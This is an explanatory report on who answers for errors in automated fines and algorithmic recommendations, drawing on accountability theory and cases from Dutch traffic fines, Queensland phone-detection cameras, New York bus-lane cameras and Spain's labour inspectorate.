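# Automated sanctions and algorithmic recommendations: who is accountable for errors

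## Automatic penalties, machine recommendations and what accountability means

Public bodies and companies use software in two main ways when they penalise people. In an automated sanction, a fine, debt notice, benefit cut or account suspension takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. In an algorithmic recommendation, software produces a score, ranking, flag or proposed outcome, and a person with the authority to decide makes the decision. In a hybrid system, a person decides one step, such as whether somebody broke a rule, and software decides another, such as how much they pay.

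The software does not have to be artificial intelligence. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, counts fixed rules and ordinary programmed logic as automated decision-making. Some of the most important systems here do little more than compare two dates or two sums of money.

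All of these systems make mistakes. A false positive is a case that the system flags or penalises although the person did nothing wrong. When one occurs, several parties might have to answer for it: the official whose name is on the letter, the agency or company that uses the system (its operating body), or the supplier that built it. Which of them does depends a good deal on what each did in the process that led to the penalty.

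### The seven steps of a sanction

To the person who receives it, a penalty looks like a single act. Making one, and correcting it if it is wrong, takes seven steps:

1. Select the case.
2. Establish the facts.
3. Apply the rule, that is, decide whether the facts amount to a breach.
4. Choose the penalty.
5. Issue it, so that it takes effect.
6. Review it inside the operating body.
7. Hear the appeal, before a court, tribunal or other outside body.

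An invented case shows how the work can be divided in different ways. A company registry fines firms that file their annual accounts after 30 June. The fine is 200 euros for a delay of up to a month and 600 euros after that. The law lets the registry waive or reduce the fine if a firm had a good reason for filing late. A small bakery files on 2 July because its owner was in hospital, and encloses a letter explaining this.

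| Step | Automated sanction | Hybrid system | Human decision on a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Select | Software lists every late firm | Software lists every late firm | Software scores late firms; an officer works from the top of the list |
| 2. Facts | Software reads the filing date | An officer reads the file | The officer reads the file and the score |
| 3. Rule | Software finds a breach | The officer decides whether there is a breach or a good excuse | The officer decides, with a proposed finding on the screen |
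| 4. Penalty | Software sets 200 euros | Software sets 200 euros | The officer accepts or changes a proposed 200 euros |
| 5. Issue | Software sends the notice | Software sends the notice | The officer signs the notice |
| 6. Review | An officer, if the bakery objects | A second officer, if the bakery objects | A second officer, if the bakery objects |
| 7. Appeal | A tribunal | A tribunal | A tribunal |

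Without the score and the proposals, the right-hand column would describe an ordinary human decision. The bakery might get the same letter under all of these arrangements, so the letter is a poor guide to what happened. But the hospital stay is much more likely to count as an excuse in some than in others. In the automated version, nobody reads about it until the bakery objects, after the fine has taken effect. In the hybrid version, the officer can accept the excuse but cannot halve the fine, because the officer does not set the amount. Only the officer who receives a recommendation can choose between accepting the excuse and halving the fine.

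Now suppose that the bakery filed on 29 June and a fault in the registry's website recorded the wrong date. This is a false positive, and having an officer review the case may not correct it. An officer working from the same wrong date as the software will reach the same wrong result unless something prompts them to check the server records.

Lawyers often use "hybrid" more widely. Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026), a comparison of national legal systems, divides decisions into human, automated and hybrid, and counts a decision as hybrid when an official makes it on an algorithm's proposal. The narrower sense is more useful for tracing errors because it distinguishes an officer who cannot change the amount of a fine from one who can but does not.

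### Formal authority and discretion

Formal authority is the legal power to make a decision, regardless of who or what determines its content in practice. At the invented registry, the registrar holds this authority in every column of the table, including the one where no staff member knows about the bakery.

Ferrari Zumbini's comparison shows that legislators have secured this result in different ways. Spain's Law 40/2015 defines an automated administrative act as one without the direct involvement of a civil servant, but still attributes it to the public authority. Under Austrian federal tax law, a decision counts as approved by the competent authority because that authority's IT system generated it. Some statutes go further and create a "deemed decision", in which the law treats a computer's output as the decision of a named office-holder. By contrast, Italy's Law 132/2025 allows public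 bodies to use AI only to support a decision, and a human being remains solely responsible for the result. Ferrari Zumbini thinks it remains to be seen how Italian authorities will apply this. Such rules establish who the legal author of a decision is, but not who worked out its content.

Discretion is a decision-maker's legal freedom to choose between outcomes in light of a person's circumstances. The registry's power to reduce a fine is an example. Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis (2021) explain in *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* that legislators grant such powers because they cannot foresee every situation. The drawback is that officials may treat similar people differently. German law allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and there is no discretion, either in interpreting the conditions or in choosing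 the outcome. English law is less strict. If a public body replaces the individual judgement Parliament asked for with a rigid algorithmic rule, a court may find that it has unlawfully "fettered" its discretion.

The German line depends on being able to tell where discretion begins, and software makes that harder. Ferrari Zumbini describes how automation moves the exercise of discretion to an earlier stage. To automate a hospital waiting list, an authority has to decide in advance how much weight to give a patient's age relative to the severity of the illness, and the software then applies those weights. At the registry, whoever chose to build software that never reduces a fine exercised the registrar's discretion for every late firm in the country, perhaps without noticing.

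### From caseworkers to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) described this shift in two Dutch organisations from which street-level bureaucrats had disappeared. The term comes from the political scientist Michael Lipsky and refers to officials who meet citizens in person and have so much latitude in handing out benefits and penalties that their habits in effect become the policy.

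One of these agencies awarded student grants. Its officials knew many applicants personally and judged them as they saw fit. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education. Officials might give a girl less than a boy on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. But automating one step forced the agency to standardise the step before it, so officials had less discretion after each round of automation. By the early 1980s, they still formally assessed every application but could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed.

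Bovens and Zouridis call this intermediate stage a screen-level bureaucracy, and say a new Student Finance Act formally confirmed it in 1986. From then on, staff typed in the forms, and the computer made and printed the decisions. A person assessed an application only if the student objected. In the 1990s applicants began to enter their own data, and the typists' jobs began to disappear too. A system-level bureaucracy was emerging, made up of designers, legal specialists, managers and a help desk, in which nobody handled individual cases unless someone complained. In terms of the seven steps, the agency had moved from recommendations to automated decisions within a few years. This was a small change for the official at the desk in about 1985, because pressing the button had already meant little.

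Speeding fines changed in the same way, but in one step. Before 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge had the last word. That year the Netherlands moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law, and a new collection agency began turning camera data into fines with no human intervention. A prosecutor might previously have reduced the fine for a driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing, but the new law did not permit this. At first the agency did not print its telephone number on the notice.

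On this account, discretion moved to the people who write the system. Designers and legal policy staff decide what a vague term in a statute means and how one database feeds another, and each choice then governs every case. The designers of the student grant system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that the administrative court rejected. A designer's misunderstanding of a rule harms more people than a caseworker's because it affects everyone in the system, not just one caseworker's cases. But because the mistake is the same each time, one judgment can expose it.

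Bovens and Zouridis see some benefit in the change, because a computer, unlike an official, is not influenced by seeing who came by car. But they worry that rules without exceptions can be arbitrary in a new way, and that nobody checks the system's designers. They suggest that parliament examine how agencies translate statutes into code, that citizens be able to inspect the decision trees, and that hardship clauses let people raise circumstances the software leaves out.

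Much of the original account still held when two of its authors and a colleague returned to the subject. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that a computer decided 77 per cent of Dutch applications for child benefit in 2014, and some 90 per cent of about 11 million annual tax returns. Civil servants handled the rest, often because fraud-risk rules had flagged them. The paper also found that agencies were linked in chains. The tax authority's computer establishes a person's income, and other bodies use that figure for means-tested payments. Step 2 of a sanction may therefore take place in a different organisation from step 5, which makes a wrong fact harder to trace and correct.

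Other research they cite qualifies the thesis. Some inspectors went on behaving strategically after their work became digital, and a study by Jorna and Wagenaar found that operational staff still had room for interpretation, for instance in what they chose to enter, but that the systems concealed it. The thesis also covers only large agencies that process routine cases under detailed rules, and its main evidence is a handful of Dutch case studies by the people who proposed it.

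### What accountability requires

If designers make decisions that caseworkers used to make, it matters whether anyone can hold the designers to account. People sometimes use "accountability" loosely to mean something like openness or good management. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it more narrowly, in a way that can be checked against the facts, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

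Besides courts, Bovens lists political forums, such as parliaments and voters; administrative forums, such as ombudsmen and auditors; professional bodies with disciplinary powers; and social forums, such as interest groups and client panels, which often cannot impose consequences. An ombudsman who cannot punish anybody still counts as a forum, because parliament may act on the findings. An agency that puts its source code online becomes more transparent, but this alone does not make it accountable, because no particular body has to examine the code and the agency need not answer questions about it.

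If the bakery appeals, the registry has to justify the fine before a tribunal that can cancel it, which meets the definition of accountability. If the bakery pays without protest, as most Dutch drivers did, the tribunal never hears of the case. A fault that affects thousands of firms may then go unnoticed until an auditor examines the whole pattern of fines. Even when an appeal succeeds, the registry has to answer for the fine, but the designer who decided that software would never reduce a fine does not.

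Legal liability is narrower than accountability. It is a duty to pay compensation or bear some other legal penalty, and in Bovens's scheme it is one of several possible consequences. A minister may resign over a faulty system even though no court has found anyone liable. An agency may also pay to settle a claim without explaining what went wrong, which compensates the claimant but provides very little accountability.

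Moral blame, by contrast, depends on what a particular person did, knew and could have done. It is hard to assign in large organisations because so many people contribute to a policy that outsiders cannot tell who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member it chooses, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Bovens considers the last option the most morally adequate, but it is also the most laborious, and courts and auditors often turn to the organisation instead. That fits the law in the countries Ferrari Zumbini compares, where the authority answers for an automated decision as it would for its own, and also for how it chose, configured and supervised the system. An organisation can therefore owe an explanation for harm even when no single employee's contribution was blameworthy.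 Theories differ on who deserves blame in such cases.

### Automation bias and the choice between the two designs

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without checking enough, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when the officer signs a fine that the registry's software proposed using a wrong date. In an error of omission, a person overlooks something because the software gave no warning, as when the officer does not open the hospital letter because nothing on the screen points to it. Trust in the machine is not the only cause of such errors. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, notes that reviewers often lack the time, context or skills to judge the case themselves, and that some follow the computer's advice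 to reduce their own responsibility.

Full automation removes the person who could have noticed the error, who is also the most obvious candidate for blame. The body operating the system still has to answer for the error, but it may have no one who can explain why a particular firm received a particular fine, beyond saying that the software worked as written. When the system only makes a recommendation, an officer has formal authority and can override it, but may have only a few minutes per case and no access to the data behind the score. The EDPS adds that operators may hesitate to override the system for fear of the consequences if it later proves right. Some scholars call the result "quasi-automation", and the EDPS warns against using a human in the process to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

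The officer's presence would count if it amounted to meaningful human involvement, which means review by a person who has the competence, information, time and authority to change the outcome, and who uses them. This also matters legally because Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, restricts certain decisions based solely on automated processing.

It is unclear which design produces fewer errors. Bovens and Zouridis cite research from 2000 by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where expert systems (programs that encode specialist rules) fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis concluded that the screen-level arrangement, in which a computer partly guides an official, might be only the third-best option. This is early evidence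 about rule-based programs, and it measures whether decisions were legally sound, a test that the fine for the driver with the missing road sign would pass.

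## Traffic cameras that fine automatically and cameras whose images a person checks

The speeding fine is the most familiar automated sanction and the strongest case for automating a penalty from start to finish. Whether a car exceeded the limit is a yes-or-no matter that an instrument can measure more reliably than a person at the roadside. There are also far too many cases for lengthy procedures. Dutch authorities imposed nearly eight million traffic fines in 2024, most of them for speeding offences detected by automatic systems, as de Wilde and Nauta report in *Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften* (2025). Their study is the first full evaluation of the 1990 law behind these fines, known in the Netherlands as the Mulder Act, or Wahv. Under the criminal procedure it replaced, many drivers did not pay the settlement that police or prosecutors offered,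 and the state then had to hold a hearing with a judge, a prosecutor and a clerk for a minor offence.

### From the camera to the notice

A fixed camera measures a car's speed and photographs its number plate. The data go to the Central Judicial Collection Agency (CJIB), where software registers the case, filters it and adds missing details. The vehicle register supplies the name and address of the car's registered keeper. Another CJIB system looks up the standard fine for the offence and draws up the notice, which the agency sends to the keeper.

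In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis described this process as running without human intervention. But in its *besluit n.a.v. WOO-verzoek van 20 oktober 2023* (2024), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, CJIB explains that investigating officers on its own staff assess the photographs from fixed cameras and average-speed checks and establish the offence. Police officers do the same for mobile radar. De Wilde and Nauta likewise found that an officer formally imposes each fine, while software sets the amount. An official therefore looks at an ordinary case, so the Dutch speeding fine is, strictly speaking, a hybrid system.

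The officer has little to decide, though, and can reject an unclear photograph but cannot lower the fine. The officer has also heard nothing from the driver. The agency's letter gives no figures for how long officers spend on each photograph or how many they reject, so it is hard to judge how much this check adds.

Dutch law may not require much human checking before a fine is imposed. The courts considered the question in cases that involved no cameras. Every day the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, compares the vehicle register with the registers of insurance and roadworthiness tests, and keepers whose vehicles lack either can expect a fine. In 2015 the appeal court that handles Mulder cases ruled that no authorised officer had imposed such a fine. It assumed that the process was fully automatic and left too little room for special circumstances. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2016, holding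 that an officer can have the power to impose a fine even if nobody has first examined whether special circumstances exist. De Wilde and Nauta maintain that an RDW officer does in fact decide on each fine.

The keeper has to give those reasons on appeal. The first appeal goes to the public prosecutor, the next to a local judge, and a further one to the appeal court if the fine exceeds 110 euros. Under the text of the Act in the official gazette, Staatsblad (1997), the prosecutor also supervises how officers use their power to fine, so the judge is the first fully independent person to review a case.

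### Why the registered keeper pays

A photograph of a number plate identifies the car but not the driver who committed the offence. To find out who was driving, the state would have to write to every keeper, wait for an answer and investigate when none came. Article 5 of the Mulder Act avoids this by making the keeper pay when the authorities have not identified the driver on the spot. The authorities can look up the keeper in a database. In a 2026 note to the Dutch parliament, DSP-groep, one of the two research firms behind the evaluation, called this rule the backbone of the system's efficiency.

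Under Article 8, the keeper escapes the fine by showing one of three things: somebody used the car against the keeper's will and the keeper could not have prevented it, a business had rented the car out for no more than three months, or the keeper had already sold it. Naming the driver is not enough. The courts have added that the police must fine the driver if they had a realistic opportunity to stop the driver.

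Joost Falk challenged this rule after he was fined 240 guilders, about 109 euros, in February 1998 because the driver of his car had failed to give way to a pedestrian at a crossing. Falk gave the prosecutor the driver's name and address. He added that he had since gone bankrupt and fallen out with the driver, so he had no real prospect of getting the money back. The prosecutor, a district court judge and the Supreme Court all held that he still had to pay. Falk then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the fine violated the presumption of innocence.

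In *Falk v. the Netherlands* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights agreed with Falk that the presumption of innocence applied, because even a minor traffic offence counts as criminal under the European Convention on Human Rights. But states may use presumptions of fact or law against an accused person within reasonable limits, which depend on what is at stake and on whether the person can mount a defence. The judges found that the Dutch rule served road safety and spared the courts an unacceptable burden. A keeper could still go to a court with full powers and rely on the exceptions in Article 8 of the Dutch law, or argue that the police could have stopped the driver. A majority declared the complaint manifestly ill-founded and therefore inadmissible, so the case never reached a judgment on the merits.

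The judges also relied on a 1993 Dutch Supreme Court ruling, which held that the state does not blame the keeper for the offence but only makes the keeper liable to pay on the driver's behalf, and that the keeper can reclaim the money under civil law. This distinction is real only if the driver is willing and able to pay, which was Falk's difficulty. De Wilde and Nauta find it notable that the Court seems to accept a fine even where the keeper can prove that somebody else was driving. Falk had only lent out his car, so in ordinary language he was a false positive, even though the fine was legally correct. Fining a keeper who was not driving would otherwise be a common mistake, so this rule is part of the reason the system's error rate is low.

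### What drivers can contest and what they cannot

It is fairly easy to hold the authorities to account for a single speeding fine. The disputed fact is a number from a certified instrument, and the keeper can check the amount of the fine against a published tariff. A photograph usually shows the car. Laser guns mostly produce no picture, so the prosecution service tells officers who use one to stop the driver in principle, and to give written reasons if they fine the keeper without a photograph or video. Appealing is also cheap because there is no court fee, although a keeper who goes to the judge normally has to deposit security first.

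In 2023, keepers or drivers appealed to the prosecutor against just over 6 per cent of fines, and a third of those appeals succeeded. That amounts to about 2 per cent of all fines, or very roughly 160,000 at the 2024 volume. This is not the cameras' error rate, because the figure covers every kind of Mulder fine, including those that officers impose in the street, and prosecutors sometimes lower a fine because of hardship or the circumstances of the offence. (A driver who can prove that a road sign was missing may thus have better prospects than the one Bovens and Zouridis described.) On the other hand, some people who did nothing wrong surely paid because it was less trouble than appealing.

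An appeal works less well when the fault is in the tariff, because proving that the camera was wrong does not change the tariff. Since 1994, Mulder fines have risen by more than 220 per cent, against inflation of about 70 per cent. DSP-groep attributes much of this to increases that ministers adopted to fill gaps in the national budget. A keeper who misses the deadline pays 50 per cent more after the first reminder, and the total doubles after the second, so a 100-euro fine becomes 300 euros. These surcharges fall hardest on people who do not open their post or cannot understand it. Parliament is the natural place to challenge the tariff, and the lower house has pressed for lower fines, but the government declined because of the cost. By DSP-groep's figures, the state imposed about 930 million euros in fines in 2025, and would have imposed about 715 million at the level of comparable criminal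 fines.

The other weak point is the vehicle register, which may list the wrong person even when the camera records the speed and number plate correctly. Steven Romet reported his driving licence stolen in November 1995, but the authorities did not invalidate it until March 1997. By then thieves had used it to register 1,737 cars in his name, according to Naharnet's *Dutch Fraudsters Register 1,737 Cars Under One Man's Name*. He received fines and summonses, and was detained because he could not pay. He also lost benefits, because officials inferred from the number of cars that he was well off. According to *European Court*, a case summary by the Dutch human rights lawyers' group NJCM, he asked various authorities in 1996 to put things right, without success, and the vehicle authority later refused to cancel the registrations retrospectively. In *Romet v. the Netherlands* (2012), the European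 Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to private life and awarded him damages.

Romet's case was extreme, but the register also caused trouble for people whose details were correct. If an owner scrapped a car, or left a moped in pieces in a shed, without telling the vehicle authority, the authority fined the owner every three months for having no insurance, although there had been only one omission. De Wilde and Nauta report that the authority now imposes this fine at most twice a year, sends warnings and contacts people whose fines are piling up. The tariff and the daily comparison remain, and officials have mostly added human judgement afterwards, when somebody is already in difficulty.

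### Queensland: software flags, people confirm

It is harder to establish that a driver is holding a phone than to measure a car's speed, because software that has to identify a dark shape in a photograph can make errors that a radar cannot. The Australian state of Queensland uses such software to look for drivers on the phone and people without a seatbelt. It began in July 2021 with cameras from the company Acusensus, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. People decide whether to act on the software's recommendations.

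In Queensland, software first discards images that probably show no offence. It crops the rest to protect the identity of the people in the car, and an employee of the supplier checks each one. The images that employee doesn't reject go to the Queensland Revenue Office, where two officials review every potential offence before the office issues a fine. A person who disagrees with the fine can go to court. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the number of cases at each stage in 2024, which can be used to calculate the share rejected.

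| Who checks | Cases received | Cases passed on | Share rejected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Software | 208.4 million | 2.7 million | 98.7% |
| Supplier's staff | 2.7 million | 137,000 | about 95% |
| Revenue Office officials | 137,000 | 114,000 fines | about 17% |

Together, the two rounds of human review rejected almost 96 per cent of what the software had flagged. If Queensland had issued a fine for every flag, it would have sent out about 2.7 million notices instead of 114,000. However, the software can assess the same photograph once for a phone and once for a seatbelt, so there can be more assessments than drivers. The 114,000 also include fines that the office later withdrew.

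The audit office explains that many cases go to the supplier's staff so that people can check more of the software's results while its accuracy improves. A flag in this system marks a case as worth checking, and the figures therefore do not mean that the software failed 96 per cent of the time. They do show that the reviewers were not simply approving what they received, as experiments on automation bias might lead one to fear. Even the officials at the last stage, who saw only cases that a person had already confirmed, rejected one in six. The agency's letter gives no comparable figure for Dutch speed cameras.

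However, the company that owns and manages the system makes most of the rejections, and the officials with formal authority never see those cases. This is fairly harmless for drivers, because the supplier's staff can only let them off. A driver is wrongly fined only if both the supplier's employee and the officials miss the mistake. The transport department also audits the software weekly against human assessments and meets the supplier quarterly to review its performance.

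The auditors were less satisfied with what the department knew about its own safeguards. State policy has required an ethical risk assessment for AI systems since September 2024, but a year later the department had not completed one for the cameras. It had studied privacy, discrimination and accountability to some extent, but could not know whether it had found all the risks. It had no central list of the AI systems it used, and had not checked whether the boards and committees that oversee the cameras met the policy's requirements. In a reply published with the Queensland Audit Office's report, the department's head pointed out that the cameras predated the policy, but the department agreed to the recommendations. A parliamentary committee questioned the auditors about their findings in October 2025 (Queensland Parliament, *Public Briefing*, 2025). The audit and the briefing held the department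 accountable for the design of the system, which individual appeals rarely do. However, the auditors did not re-examine a sample of fines to see how many were wrong.

### The New York bus cameras

New York also had human review, but it failed. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) mounts cameras behind the windscreens of the city's buses to catch vehicles that block bus lanes and stops. The start-up Hayden AI supplied the cameras and software under an $83 million contract. In 2024 the system produced about 3,800 mistaken tickets on two routes, the M79 and the Bx35, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*.

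More than 870 tickets went to legally parked vehicles because nobody had programmed the system to recognise the stretches where parking interrupts the M79's bus lane. The remaining tickets, about 3,000, went to vehicles that may well have been in the way, but on routes still in a 60-day warning period, when drivers should have received warnings instead of fines.

Before a ticket goes out, an employee of the city's Department of Transportation is supposed to watch the video and decide whether there was a violation. This check could have caught the first fault. Johnatan Cuji, one of the drivers, pointed out that the photograph on his ticket showed him in a legal space. To catch the second fault, a reviewer would have needed the start date of enforcement and would have had to think of checking it, because the video doesn't show whether a route is still in its warning period. The department told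 NBC that a person reviews every one of the more than 40,000 violations that the city's cameras record each day. It would not disclose how many people do this work or explain how the reviewers had missed the errors.

The MTA cancelled the tickets and promised to refund everyone who had paid. Its communications director, Tim Minton, cited "programming kinks" in the mapping of kerbs and the timing of warnings. Hayden AI at first referred NBC's questions to the MTA. Rose (2025) later reported in *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* that the MTA attributed the tickets for legally parked cars to a programming error by Hayden AI. The company's chief growth officer, Charley Territo, replied that the problems "had nothing to do with the AI or the technology" and were a matter of configuration. Both accounts can be true, because the software may have recognised a stationary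 car correctly but compared its position with a bad map. The supplier's distinction makes no difference to a driver with a wrong ticket, and it doesn't settle who should have tested the map before the fines began.

Appealing individually did not work much better. George Han, a dermatologist, received about a dozen wrong tickets, including three in one day, and contested them in court with little success. The letters of apology came only after he went to a local television station. In Bovens's terms, the MTA explained itself and remedied the financial harm, but the body whose employees had approved the tickets gave no explanation. Rutgers' *Human review, responsibility should be the 'core feature' of AI solutions* describes similar mistakes in Alameda, California, where the transit agency sent 110-dollar tickets to people parked legally away from a bus stop and also maintained that its staff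 were reviewing the cases.

New York has since expanded its programme, and the cameras covered 67 routes by July 2026, as Quigley reports in *The MTA bus routes that slowed down after cameras began ticketing* (2026). In 2025 they accounted for about 404,000 double-parking tickets, compared with 387,000 from police officers and traffic agents. Buses on these routes are about 5 per cent faster on average, though at least nine routes have slowed down. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports a 40 per cent fall in drivers caught blocking stops. Some drivers have adapted, for example by draping towels over their number plates. The share of images that the MTA classes as unreadable rose from about 7 per cent in 2024 to 17 per cent in early 2026, although dirty lenses and bad weather also contribute.

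The MTA said in June 2026 that a fine now requires two buses to record the same vehicle more than five minutes apart, after which city employees review the evidence. The interval protects drivers who stop briefly. It would not have helped Han, because a second bus with the same faulty map would have produced the same error.

Other authorities have kept a person in the process even for speeding. When the MTA began fining drivers for speeding through work zones on its bridges and tunnels in September 2026, it promised that a certified technician would validate each violation (Gonella, 2026, *No more warnings*). Boston plans to start issuing $125 fines from bus cameras in January 2027, according to CBS News' *MBTA to start issuing $125 fines for bus lane violations*. In Los Angeles, a couple were contesting a $293 bus-lane ticket in November 2026. *LA couple fights $293 AI bus lane ticket* (Silva,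 2026) reports their account that they never parked in the lane and were turning into a garage. They have dashcam footage to support it.

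## Spain's labour inspectorate, which has both automatic infringement notices and a tool that picks whom to inspect

For some offences, the evidence for a fine is already in a government database. In Spain, an employer must register a new worker with the social security system before the work begins, and a late registration leaves a record of the delay. The rules of the Labour and Social Security Inspectorate allow software to find these records and send the employer a notice proposing a fine, so the inspectorate has an automated sanction, at least on paper. It also has a tool for algorithmic recommendations, the Herramienta de Lucha contra el Fraude (anti-fraud tool), which looks for signs of more serious abuse and helps managers decide where to send inspectors.

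The workload explains much of the interest in software. Spain carries out more than 500,000 labour inspection actions a year and opens more than 100,000 procedures to impose penalties or recover contributions, according to the *Resolución de 30 de abril de 2025*, a decision published in the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado (BOE, 2025). The inspectorate proposed fines totalling 858 million euros in 2025, according to *La Inspección de Trabajo propuso multas por valor de 858 millones* (Europa Press, 2026).

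### From the database to the notice

In January 2021, Royal Decree-Law 2/2021 amended the statute on labour and social security offences to allow infringement notices to be issued through an automated procedure. The government set out the steps of that procedure in August in BOE's *Real Decreto 688/2021, de 3 de agosto* (2021), which took effect at the start of 2022.

Before any software runs, the inspectorate's director has to publish a resolution that defines the types of case in which the inspectorate may use automation and names the bodies in charge of the system. The director then has to issue a separate order to launch each batch of similar cases and set its criteria. The software compares the inspectorate's own data with the databases of other public bodies and generates a notice for each employer that meets the criteria. The notice carries the inspectorate's electronic seal instead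 of an official's signature. It has to state the relevant facts, how they were checked, and that the action was automated.

The inspectorate must notify the employer within 10 working days of the date on the notice. The employer then has 15 working days to respond, and the response determines whether a person examines the case.

| Employer's response | What happens next | Who has to examine the case |
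|---|---|---|
| Pays at once, with 40% off | The procedure ends | Nobody |
| Does nothing | The notice becomes a proposed decision | The authority that imposes the penalty |
| Objects to the facts or raises new circumstances | An inspector or sub-inspector writes a report | The inspector or sub-inspector, then the authority that imposes the penalty |

An infringement notice is formally only a proposal. For many social security offences, the provincial office of the General Treasury of Social Security, which collects contributions, imposes the fine. The decree lets software generate the notice and, if the employer does not respond, the proposed decision, but not the final decision. If the employer does nothing, the office has formal authority over the decision, but its file contains only what the software produced. If the employer pays, the state can collect a fine that no official has looked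 at. The same notice can therefore become an automated sanction or a recommendation, depending on what the employer does.

A case goes to an inspector if the employer cites facts or circumstances that differ from those in the notice, argues that the notice's account of the facts is insufficient, or claims to have had no fair chance to defend itself. If a sub-inspector writes the report on a serious or very serious offence, an inspector has to endorse it. An employer who accepts the facts but thinks the software applied the wrong rule does not clearly fit any of these descriptions. The article is worded more narrowly than the decree's preamble, which says an inspector will be involved wherever objections need a legal assessment, so the government probably meant to include such cases.

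An employer who loses can make an administrative appeal to a higher authority within a month, and go to court after that. An employer who has paid at the reduced rate can't use the administrative appeal.

### Article 41 and the body that has to answer

The decree applies a general rule, Article 41 of Law 40/2015, to the inspectorate. The article covers acts that a public administration performs entirely by electronic means, within an administrative procedure, without a public employee taking a direct part. Cerrillo-i-Martínez explains in *Spain* (2026) that lawyers generally take "electronic means" to include artificial intelligence. Writing the criteria for a batch of notices counts only as indirect involvement, so a notice is still automated even though the director takes part.

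Before an administration automates anything, it must name the body or bodies responsible for specifying, programming, maintaining and supervising the system and for controlling its quality. It must also name the body that will answer if somebody challenges the result, which may be a different one. For instance, the inspectorate could put its IT unit in charge of the program and make the director's office answer for the notices.

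This partly addresses the worry of Bovens and Zouridis that nobody checks the people who turn statutes into code, because an employer can find out which office wrote the specification. But the article identifies offices rather than individuals, and it does not create a forum, in Bovens's sense, where the office must explain its choices. An appeal concerns only one employer's notice. The law mentions an audit of the system and its source code, but Cerrillo-i-Martínez describes this as optional for administrations.

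Publishing details of automated systems could help where appeals do not. The inspectorate's 2025 decision created an official website, its "electronic office", which must list every automated action and describe how the system works, the accountability arrangements, and the data used to configure or train it. Cerrillo-i-Martínez, who finished writing in October 2024, found no general register of this kind in Spain. Spanish law gives people no specific right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision, though authorities must give reasons when they restrict someone's rights. Giving reasons is easy for a late registration, since one sentence is enough.

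### A procedure that has yet to start

In January 2023 the inspectorate was still testing its system for automatic infringement notices and planned to use it only for failures to register workers, according to *New regulatory and automated scheme of sanctions to tackle undeclared work* (2023), a description by the European Labour Authority (ELA), the EU agency for cross-border work. Officials from other countries went to Madrid to see the pilot in February 2024. By then, according to ELA's *Study visit to Spain*, software was generating penalties for several kinds of formal infringement, including the improper use of discounts on social security contributions. Inspectors still reviewed each penalty before the employer was notified. The system was ready to run without this review, but the inspectorate had not removed it.

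The Spanish hosts said the obstacles included public acceptance, legal compliance, human supervision and technical problems with INTEGRA, the inspectorate's case-management software, which is more than fifteen years old. ELA does not report how many of the generated penalties the inspectors rejected. That number would have helped anyone deciding whether to remove the inspectors, just as Queensland's figures show how much its camera reviewers were catching.

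Eighteen months later the government adopted a strategic plan for 2025 to 2027, published as BOE's *Resolución de 8 de septiembre de 2025* (2025). It commits the inspectorate to "keep advancing" towards automatic penalties for employers who report workers' arrivals or departures late, which implies that the work was unfinished. The plan sets no date. In *El mundo digital y la Inspección de Trabajo*, Díaz Rodríguez (2026), a professor of labour law, writes that the administration has not yet started the automated procedure and probably will not, and that the rules are unusable as they stand.

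The General Treasury has moved faster than the inspectorate. Under a resolution of April 2023, its computers issue claims for unpaid contributions and the orders that begin enforcement. Since 2025 they have also decided some applications to register or deregister workers. Díaz Rodríguez reports that both are in operation. Neither is formally a penalty, which may partly explain the faster pace. A claim for unpaid contributions depends on whether the money is due, while a fine also depends on whether the employer was to blame.

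### Choosing whom to inspect

The anti-fraud tool has been in use since 2015. Inspección de Trabajo's *Recursos y soporte del sistema de ITSS*, a chapter of its annual report, lists it among the inspectorate's technological resources for 2024. A team of specialists inside the inspectorate runs the tool, and one of them has to start and design each search, for example by choosing a sector, an area or a group of firms. The tool then searches several databases for patterns that suggest fraud. According to ELA, these include the abuse of temporary contracts, undeclared work and unequal pay between men and women. Regional inspectorates and a Special Directorate, which handles cases across several regions, use the results to plan their campaigns. The inspectorate also uses the tool for mass communications to firms.

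People therefore choose what to look for, and the software largely determines which firms come up. It gives priority to firms and sectors where a breach is more likely, but neither of ELA's accounts explains how it weighs one sign against another or how often the firms it flags turn out to be in breach. The 2025 plan provides for new "algorithmic rules" for the tool, which suggests that much of it still works by matching records against patterns that experts have written down. The plan also provides for at least one unit per region to process large volumes of data, and it lists a separate project to introduce artificial intelligence.

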